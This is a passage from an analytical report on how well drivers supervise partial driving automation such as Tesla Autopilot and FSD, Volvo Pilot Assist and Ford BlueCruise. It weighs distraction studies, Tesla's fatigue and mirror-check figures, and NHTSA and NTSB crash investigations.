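In this case, safety improves, then worsens, then improves again as failures become rarer. The least safe system is reliable enough that drivers stop watching it but not reliable enough to drive unsupervised. Once failures are more than 2.5 million miles apart, the system is safer than manual driving even if nobody supervises it.

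Nobody outside the carmakers knows *f* for a real system. The motoring association AAA tested five cars in heavy traffic. Its *Active Driving Assistance* (2025) reports a notable event every nine minutes on average, most often because another car cut in or the system centred the car poorly. AAA Mountain West Group (2025), one of its regional clubs, puts the rate at one every 3.2 miles and defines a notable event as any situation the system failed to handle. Few of these events would have ended in a crash. If one in 1,000 would have, drivers could miss 0.13% of the dangerous ones and break even under the invented crash rates, compared with 13% if only one in 100,000 would have.

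### Distraction over four weeks of use

Researchers have measured drivers' attention much more often than the failures drivers miss. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area commuters for four weeks each and filmed them on highways. Most had never used even adaptive cruise control. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) measured how much time the drivers spent on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating or grooming. It analyzed them in three groups because Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project.

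| Share of time on such tasks | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. Reagan concluded in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups. After an earlier analysis of group A, Reagan had warned in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that the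 technology might be lulling some drivers into a false sense of security.

The data from the later weeks are limited. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% amounts to nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, drinking, grooming or handling objects. One driver eating a single meal could account for much of that. Group B was the only group whose overall distraction in those weeks was significantly higher with Pilot Assist than without. In group A, the odds of distraction were 21% higher with the system on, with a range from 16% lower to 76% higher. Groups A and C took both hands off the wheel significantly more often with the system on, though for only 6% and 2% of the time.

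Group C provides most of the evidence, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its drivers had the newest software, but researchers had also stressed the system's benefits when training them, whereas groups A and B heard mainly about its limits. The study can't separate the effects of the software, the training and the drivers themselves. It appeared in a journal as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025).

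Drivers may also switch on the automation because they are about to eat or answer a message, which would be a sensible precaution if they were going to do it anyway. In that case, some of the distraction seen with the system on would otherwise have happened in manual driving, and comparing the two modes exaggerates how much distraction the system adds.

A bias in the opposite direction is also possible. The odds that drivers in Groups A and C were distracted while driving by hand were 39% and 53% higher, respectively, in the second half of the month. Habits formed with automation may have carried over into manual driving, which would raise *M* and make the automation look better by comparison. Or the drivers may just have grown comfortable in a borrowed car.

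### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Carmakers try to keep *m* low by monitoring drivers and warning those who seem inattentive. IIHS and MIT studied the effect of these warnings on 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

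In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues counted 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that stopped at the first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

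Drivers had learned to respond faster, but they had also learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant. As the weeks passed, they spent more time around the reminders looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving. Counting only escalated warnings would make supervision appear to improve, and counting only first-stage reminders would make it appear to decline steadily.

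Many of the reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, because the sensor detects turning force rather than touch. Where the video was clear enough to tell, this was true of 52% of the first-stage reminders. The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Applying those shares to the reminder rates suggests that reminders to drivers with no hands on the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. But a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. The researchers also coded behavior only around the reminders, with no manual driving for comparison.

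Drivers can still be inattentive when a system monitors their eyes instead of their hands. Pnina Gershon of the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics uses the term "check behaviors" for brief glances at the road that may prevent a camera warning without fully restoring attention, much as touching the wheel prevents a warning from a steering sensor. A driver who has learned to do this would get few warnings and still be slow to notice a failure.

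Eye movements around takeovers also suggest weaker supervision. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, reports that drivers took longer glances away from the road and made fewer glances related to driving with the system on. Of their glances down or toward the center screen, 22% lasted more than two seconds.

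In an earlier, more reassuring MIT study of Autopilot, which Dunn and colleagues also cite, drivers either anticipated tricky situations or responded to them immediately. But the study counted only situations that ended with the driver taking over, so it was unlikely to include failures that drivers missed.

### Distraction and near-crashes with the system on and off

Dunn and colleagues analyzed two projects in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded both drivers' attention and near-crashes. They did the analysis for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. In one project, 30 people drove their own cars for up to a year. In the other, 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks. Researchers coded short video clips from ordinary driving and separately searched for crashes and for near-crashes, in which someone avoided a collision by an evasive maneuver.

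| | Owners, system off | Owners, system on | Borrowers, system off | Borrowers, system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with any secondary task | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |
| Time with eyes off the road | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Off-road glances over 2 seconds | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Speeding by at least 10 mph | 17.5% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 minutes | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

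The owners were more distracted with both systems on, but did not have significantly more crashes and near-crashes. The borrowers were less distracted with both on, but had about twice as many crashes and near-crashes per minute. These crash and near-crash comparisons also count driving with only adaptive cruise control or only lane keeping as "on". According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, doing a secondary task did not significantly affect how often crashes and near-crashes happened in either project.

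Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers first test an unfamiliar system warily, then start to rely on it, and eventually may become inattentive or drowsy. That would explain the difference between owners and borrowers, and it fits Volvo groups A and B but not group C, whose drivers were also new to the car yet were distracted almost immediately.

The owners' results deserve more weight than the borrowers' as evidence about attention, because researchers matched only the owners' clips. For each clip recorded with the system on, they chose a clip of the same driver with the system available but off, at a similar speed, on the same weekday and at the same time of day. However, several owners' cars had lane keeping assistance instead of lane centring, so they did not offer true partial automation.

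The borrowers' doubled event rate is per minute, which overstates the difference per mile because people use these systems at highway speeds. The borrowers drove 217,207 miles at an average of 31 mph. If they averaged 50 mph with assistance on, subtracting those miles from the total gives equal event rates per mile with it on and off. At 60 mph, the rate with assistance on would be about 30% lower than with it off, though highway driving would then bias the comparison in the systems' favor. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* reports no statistical relationship between events and which systems were on. It appears to analyze the same project, since it has the same five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes.

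A more recent study, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding on distraction. It combined four sets of naturalistic data, including drivers with and without experience of partial automation. Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the system was on than when it was available but off. Inexperienced drivers also took longer over tasks on the center screen or instrument panel. The owners' result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one small group, but the study doesn't show how many failures drivers missed.

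Some drivers also save the automation for easier conditions. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues followed drivers for six to eight weeks. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, which describes research with the same mixed design, reports that drivers did more secondary tasks and received more system warnings as they gained experience, but used the automation less when driving was demanding. A driver who is distracted much of the time, but mainly on empty, straight roads, may miss few failures.

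A larger study may clarify whether automation causes distraction or drivers switch it on because they plan to be distracted. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech covering more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers plan to examine whether drivers turn on the system when they are about to do another task or are getting drowsy, and what role distraction and drowsiness play in crashes and near-crashes.

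### Tesla's fatigue figures

Tesla, by contrast, argues in its evidence for European regulators that supervising FSD leaves people less tired than driving manually and at least as attentive. On North American highways in 2025, its monitoring system recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD (0.44 per 1,000 miles) and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving (1.34 per 1,000 miles), a rate ratio of 0.33 (0.31 to 0.36).

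FSD could well make a long drive less tiring. But Tesla did not adjust for time of day, which strongly affects sleepiness. The sample also covers only about 0.13% of the FSD highway miles in Tesla's collision data and 0.02% of the manual highway miles, and Tesla does not explain how it chose them.

A more basic problem is whether the monitor detects fatigue equally well in both modes. The measured ratio is

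measured ratio = true ratio × (share of fatigue detected with FSD ÷ share detected in manual driving).

If FSD had no effect on fatigue, the monitor would have to detect only a third as much fatigue with FSD on as with it off to produce Tesla's result. That is a large difference, but there are reasons to expect some difference. Tesla says the cabin camera detects drowsiness and the car issues a warning when it identifies "fatigued driving patterns." If those patterns include weaving or late steering corrections, FSD removes that evidence by steering. FSD also warns drivers who look away, so a sleepy driver may get an attention warning and sit up before the monitor records fatigue. Waking the driver is a benefit, but it is different from making people less tired.

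Independent results do not show the same reduction. Among Virginia Tech's borrowers, researchers measuring eye closure found drowsiness in 5.4% of clips with both systems on and 3.4% with neither. *A multi-method approach* reports no effect of automation on fatigue. These studies don't refute Tesla's figure, because they involved other systems and far fewer miles, and the borrowers' clips were not matched for time of day. But they are a reason to check it against a measure that works the same way whether the driver or the system is steering. Tesla could have people label drowsiness in a random sample of cabin video from both modes, without telling them which mode was on.

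### Warnings and mirror checks before lane changes

Tesla also counted how often its monitor had warned the driver in the seven seconds before FSD changed lanes. Over two months in late 2025, this happened in 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, or about 13 million. Tesla calls this "exceptionally rare." If warnings were as common during the rest of the drive, drivers would get one roughly every five minutes.

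The 2.5% figure could overstate inattention, because most of these warnings were prompts to put hands on the wheel. Only 0.6% of lane changes followed a prompt to look at the road. The figure could also understate inattention, since a driver can look away briefly or make check glances without triggering a warning. There is no equivalent figure for manual driving, so the 2.5% can't show whether FSD makes drivers more or less attentive. Tesla nonetheless used it to support a request to let FSD start maneuvers even after warning the driver.

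Counts of attention warnings depend on how well the system detects inattention. IIHS tested whether 14 partial automation systems responded when someone covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, looked down or took their hands off the wheel. None met all of its requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. A system that misses some inattentive drivers will issue fewer warnings, which makes its drivers look more attentive than they are.

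Tesla's study of mirror checks includes manual driving. It covers 28,307 lane changes in Europe by the company's engineering drivers and records whether the driver made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before crossing the line.

| Lane changes with at least one check | Manual | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

This comparison is fairer than the one in the fatigue study because the same monitor classified gaze in both modes. But Tesla counts a glance at the car's screen as a relevant check, along with glances at mirrors and side windows. The screen shows nearby traffic, but it also shows music and navigation. Mueller and colleagues used film of drivers with the same kind of display and could not reliably tell whether they were looking at it for driving-related reasons. A result for mirrors and side windows alone would be more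 convincing.

Engineering drivers also don't represent customers well. Supervising the car is their job, they know that Tesla is recording them, and Tesla trains them to use FSD with as little input as possible. The results show that trained people can supervise FSD attentively, but they are weak evidence of how well a commuter supervises it in the second year of ownership, when the commuter may have gone months without seeing it fail seriously.

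Tesla says it found similar results on demonstration drives by people who were not trained safety drivers. This addresses the effect of training but not of familiarity. Dunn and colleagues would expect people to be most wary during a demonstration, and drivers in the Volvo and Autopilot studies changed their behavior over weeks. Tesla could test for complacency directly by following the same customers from their first month with FSD through their second year.

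### From distraction to crashes

Studies of attention make it plausible that lapses in supervision could cancel the gains from automation, but they can't establish that this has happened, because the share of time a driver looks away can differ from *m*, the share of automation failures the driver misses. A failure may develop slowly enough for the driver to look up in time, and a driver who is watching the road may still not notice it.

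The Virginia Tech owners show how much depends on the link between the two. They spent 1.6 times as much time looking off the road with the system on as with it off. Glances longer than two seconds made up 22 times as large a share of their off-road glances, although the system-off figure is based on only about one such glance. Suppose a system fails once every 100,000 miles, and a driver who watched as carefully as in manual driving would miss 1% of failures. With the earlier values of *M* and *r*, that driver's crash rate would be 0.2 per million miles.

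If missed failures rise in proportion to time spent looking away, the crash rate becomes 0.26, still about half the manual rate. If they rise in proportion to long glances, it becomes 2.3, nearly five times the manual rate. So the same observations of drivers are compatible with either a large benefit or a serious hazard, even when *f* is known.

Crash rates are more direct evidence because they already include the effects of drivers' lapses. If a fair comparison found fewer crashes with the system engaged, subtracting a further penalty for distraction would count those lapses twice. Tesla's lower collision rate with FSD would be evidence that supervision is good enough at present, to the extent that the difference isn't due to drivers using FSD on easier miles. That could change with the next software version if failures become rarer but drivers' attention falls by even more. Crash rates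 with the system on would also miss any bad habits that people carry into manual driving.

Measuring *m* requires counting both the failures that drivers catch and those they miss. Missed failures include fatal crashes such as those in the federal investigation report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from the NTSB. Caught failures are much harder to count, because drivers take over for many reasons and most takeovers don't prevent a crash. A carmaker could replay a random sample of takeovers in simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. If drivers had prevented 990 crashes and missed ten failures over 100 million miles, *f* would be 10 per million miles and *m* would be 1%. Repeating the calculation for new and experienced users, and for each major software version, would show whether drivers'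 attention is declining faster than the system is improving.

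## What investigated crashes show about supervision

Crash investigations are the best record of the automation failures that drivers miss. A crash count records only that a car hit something while partial automation was on. Investigators can also use the car's logs, its cameras and the road layout to work out when the hazard became visible, where the driver was looking and whether anyone braked. They can then often tell a driver who couldn't have avoided the crash from one who wasn't watching.

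### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had crashed at emergency scenes, and closed the case in April 2024. Its crash analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For 446 crashes, investigators studied video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and the driver's inputs just before impact. The other 510 came from reports under the Standing General Order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

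| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering, apparently by accident, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
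| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, 467 crashes in all. The frontal crashes provide the clearest evidence about attention. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight.

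In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. At 70 mph, a car covers about 510 feet in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 390 feet. With three seconds, the same driver would hit the obstacle at roughly 40 mph.

In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% steered that late or not at all. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

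The main weakness of these figures is that there are no comparable ones for manual driving. People driving by hand also run into things in plain view, and NHTSA did not measure how often they have five seconds' warning. The agency also went a little beyond its data in its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), where it said that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal crashes, although it had timed only about half of them.

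The accidental steering overrides are a different failure of supervision. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's lane centring, but the car kept its speed, so the driver could think it was still steering itself. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The other 12, about 5% of the 251 relevant crashes in the detailed analysis, could fall outside Tesla's five-second window. That share gives some idea of how many crashes the window might miss through this one kind of mistake.

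NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged for a system that did so much of the driving. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own requirements for showing attention. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. In the other systems it tested, lane centring resumed by itself after a driver adjusted the steering. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

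### The recall and the crashes that followed

In December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all of its US cars with Autopilot, about 2.03 million. The company did not accept NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to add warnings and alerts.

The remedy was a software update that made attention alerts larger on some models and monitored drivers more closely just after they engaged Autopilot and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that makes a steering override cancel cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realizes Autopilot is off.

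NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, received the update. But NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, so on the day it closed the original investigation, it opened another to check (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), its letter to Tesla, lists nine frontal crashes, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. When NHTSA's test center covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when warnings began between the updated and older software. The setting meant to prevent confusion after an override was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving.

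The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they can't show whether it helped. NHTSA identified about 17 crashes a month of these three types in the year to August 2023, and fewer than five a month in the four months or so after the recall. The two rates are not comparable, because the later count was preliminary and included only cars that had already installed the update.

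NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage in cars with and without the update, which would settle this question. The agency does not appear to have published the mileage or a conclusion.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Like Tesla drivers, some drivers of other cars stop watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't issue regulations, examined two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars at night. The details below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

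| | San Antonio, February 2024 | Philadelphia, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph | 72 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Longest time the stopped car could have been in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's condition | Distracted, mostly by the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
| Last attention warning before impact | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
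| Monitoring system's assessment in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Ford's monitoring system did not detect either driver's inattention in the final seconds. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for five straight seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The San Antonio driver looked ahead for about one of the last five seconds before the crash, split over three glances. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. His glances resemble the "check behaviors" that Gershon describes.

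In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road for the full five seconds. But a photograph from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of it.

The cars were also poorly equipped for the hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Yet drivers can use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to respond in such conditions. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence rating.

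An attentive driver was therefore the only real safeguard, but Ford's owner's manual did not explain the 65 mph cutoff. This was a failure of design as well as attention. It is reasonable to expect drivers to watch the road, but how closely they watch depends partly on what they believe the car can handle.

Other drivers had just avoided the same stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, a woman controlling her speed manually changed lanes quickly and passed safely. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB could not determine when that driver moved out of the way, so the Ford driver may have had less than five seconds to see the stopped cars.

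The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on automation. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was sober, knew the system well and had a long, clear view. In Philadelphia, the NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above the legal limit of 0.08, and she was driving 27 mph over the speed limit. She might well have crashed without BlueCruise, though nobody can know how she would have driven by hand. The system may have made using a phone easier, but it was also keeping the car in its lane.

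The NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and recognize phones in the driver's line of sight. It also recommended that BlueCruise work only when automatic emergency braking is on and that it allow less speeding. At the time of the crashes, drivers could set Ford's speed-limit assistance to cruise at up to 20 mph over the posted limit, or leave it off.

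### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's Autopilot findings may not apply to FSD, because FSD has different software and newer driver monitoring. The agency has been investigating two problems with FSD.

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, and in October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it detects when sun glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

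Drivers may find this kind of failure unusually hard to catch. The model in the previous section used a single average for the share of failures that drivers miss, but glare and fog can blind the driver and the cameras at once. The system then fails most often when the driver is least able to help. Even a driver who can see well cannot directly tell what the cameras are missing, so a late warning leaves little time to work it out.

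Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the problem with glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated system. The agency also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

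NHTSA has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must conduct before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, and includes six more incidents that NHTSA (2026) considers potentially related. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

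NHTSA opened the other inquiry in October 2025 to investigate traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the reports, a Tesla on FSD entered an intersection against a red light and then collided with other vehicles, according to Carrier Management, which adds that Tesla issued an FSD update the same week. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), asking for information on how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

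Three-quarters of the original incidents did not end in a crash, so they provide rare evidence of failures that did no damage. But dividing the 14 crashes by the 58 incidents is not a sound way to estimate how often drivers miss FSD's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time at a red light will seldom report it to a regulator, whereas a serious crash usually generates a report. Publicity also prompts complaints, so although All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge* reports that NHTSA later counted at least 80 violations, the increase does not show that FSD was running more red lights.

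### A fatal crash with two accounts

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road at high speed in Katy, Texas, crossed a yard and hit a brick house, killing a woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system. Three days later, Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. As of TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), investigators had not verified Elluswamy's account or confirmed whether FSD was on.

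Both accounts could be true. Driver assistance systems generally let a driver press the accelerator to exceed the set speed without switching the system off. FSD might have been steering while the driver controlled the speed, or he might have taken over completely some seconds earlier. He could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake while trying to correct something FSD had done. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, the crash could be reported as "engaged" in any of these cases, although they imply very different things about who caused it.

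Logs of the pedals, steering and system status could establish what happened, but not necessarily why the driver pressed the pedal. Tesla also has an interest in the answer, so investigators need to examine the data themselves. NHTSA has separately rejected a petition that blamed an electronic flaw for sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. It found no evidence that the flaw caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). That makes Elluswamy's account more plausible, but it doesn't show whether FSD was on in Katy or what it did before the driver accelerated.

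A crash in Batavia, Illinois, that March is ambiguous for another reason. A Model Y turning left at 24 mph hit an oncoming pickup that had the right of way, and a passenger in the Tesla died. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged." But Tesla redacted the software version and its account of the crash. FSD is more likely than Autopilot, which isn't designed to turn at intersections. Under the 30-second rule, though, the system could be reported as engaged even if the driver had already taken over, so the public evidence doesn't fully support the headline.

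### Why case files can't give a crash rate

Investigators mostly see crashes serious enough to attract attention. Ford filed only 35 reports of crashes with partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, according to the NTSB, and three of them (9%) involved deaths. Tesla's share was about 2% in July 2026, its record month. Ford's BlueCruise is used on fast roads, which may explain part of the difference, but Ford probably also hears of a smaller share of its milder crashes than Tesla does.

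NHTSA's files have a similar gap even for Tesla. NHTSA found that Tesla receives crash data largely when an airbag or other explosive restraint deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The files also omit crashes that the driver or the system prevented, so an investigator can establish that one driver ignored a stopped truck for ten seconds, but not how often other drivers braked for one or how often cars stopped by themselves while their drivers were looking at a phone.

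In the investigated crashes, drivers supervising partial automation in both Teslas and Fords failed to react to hazards in plain view, and the monitoring meant to keep them attentive did not prevent this. The effect on overall safety depends on how often this happens and how often people driving by hand would have crashed instead.

The case files on the 211 frontal crashes cannot show whether Autopilot made such crashes more or less common, because that depends on how often the same people would have crashed driving by hand on the same roads. If Teslas drove 3 billion miles on Autopilot during the period NHTSA studied, they had one frontal crash every 14 million miles. If the same drivers would have had one every 10 million miles by hand, Autopilot prevented more frontal crashes than it caused, even if all 211 drivers were looking away. But Autopilot made frontal crashes more common if those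 drivers would have had one every 20 million miles by hand.
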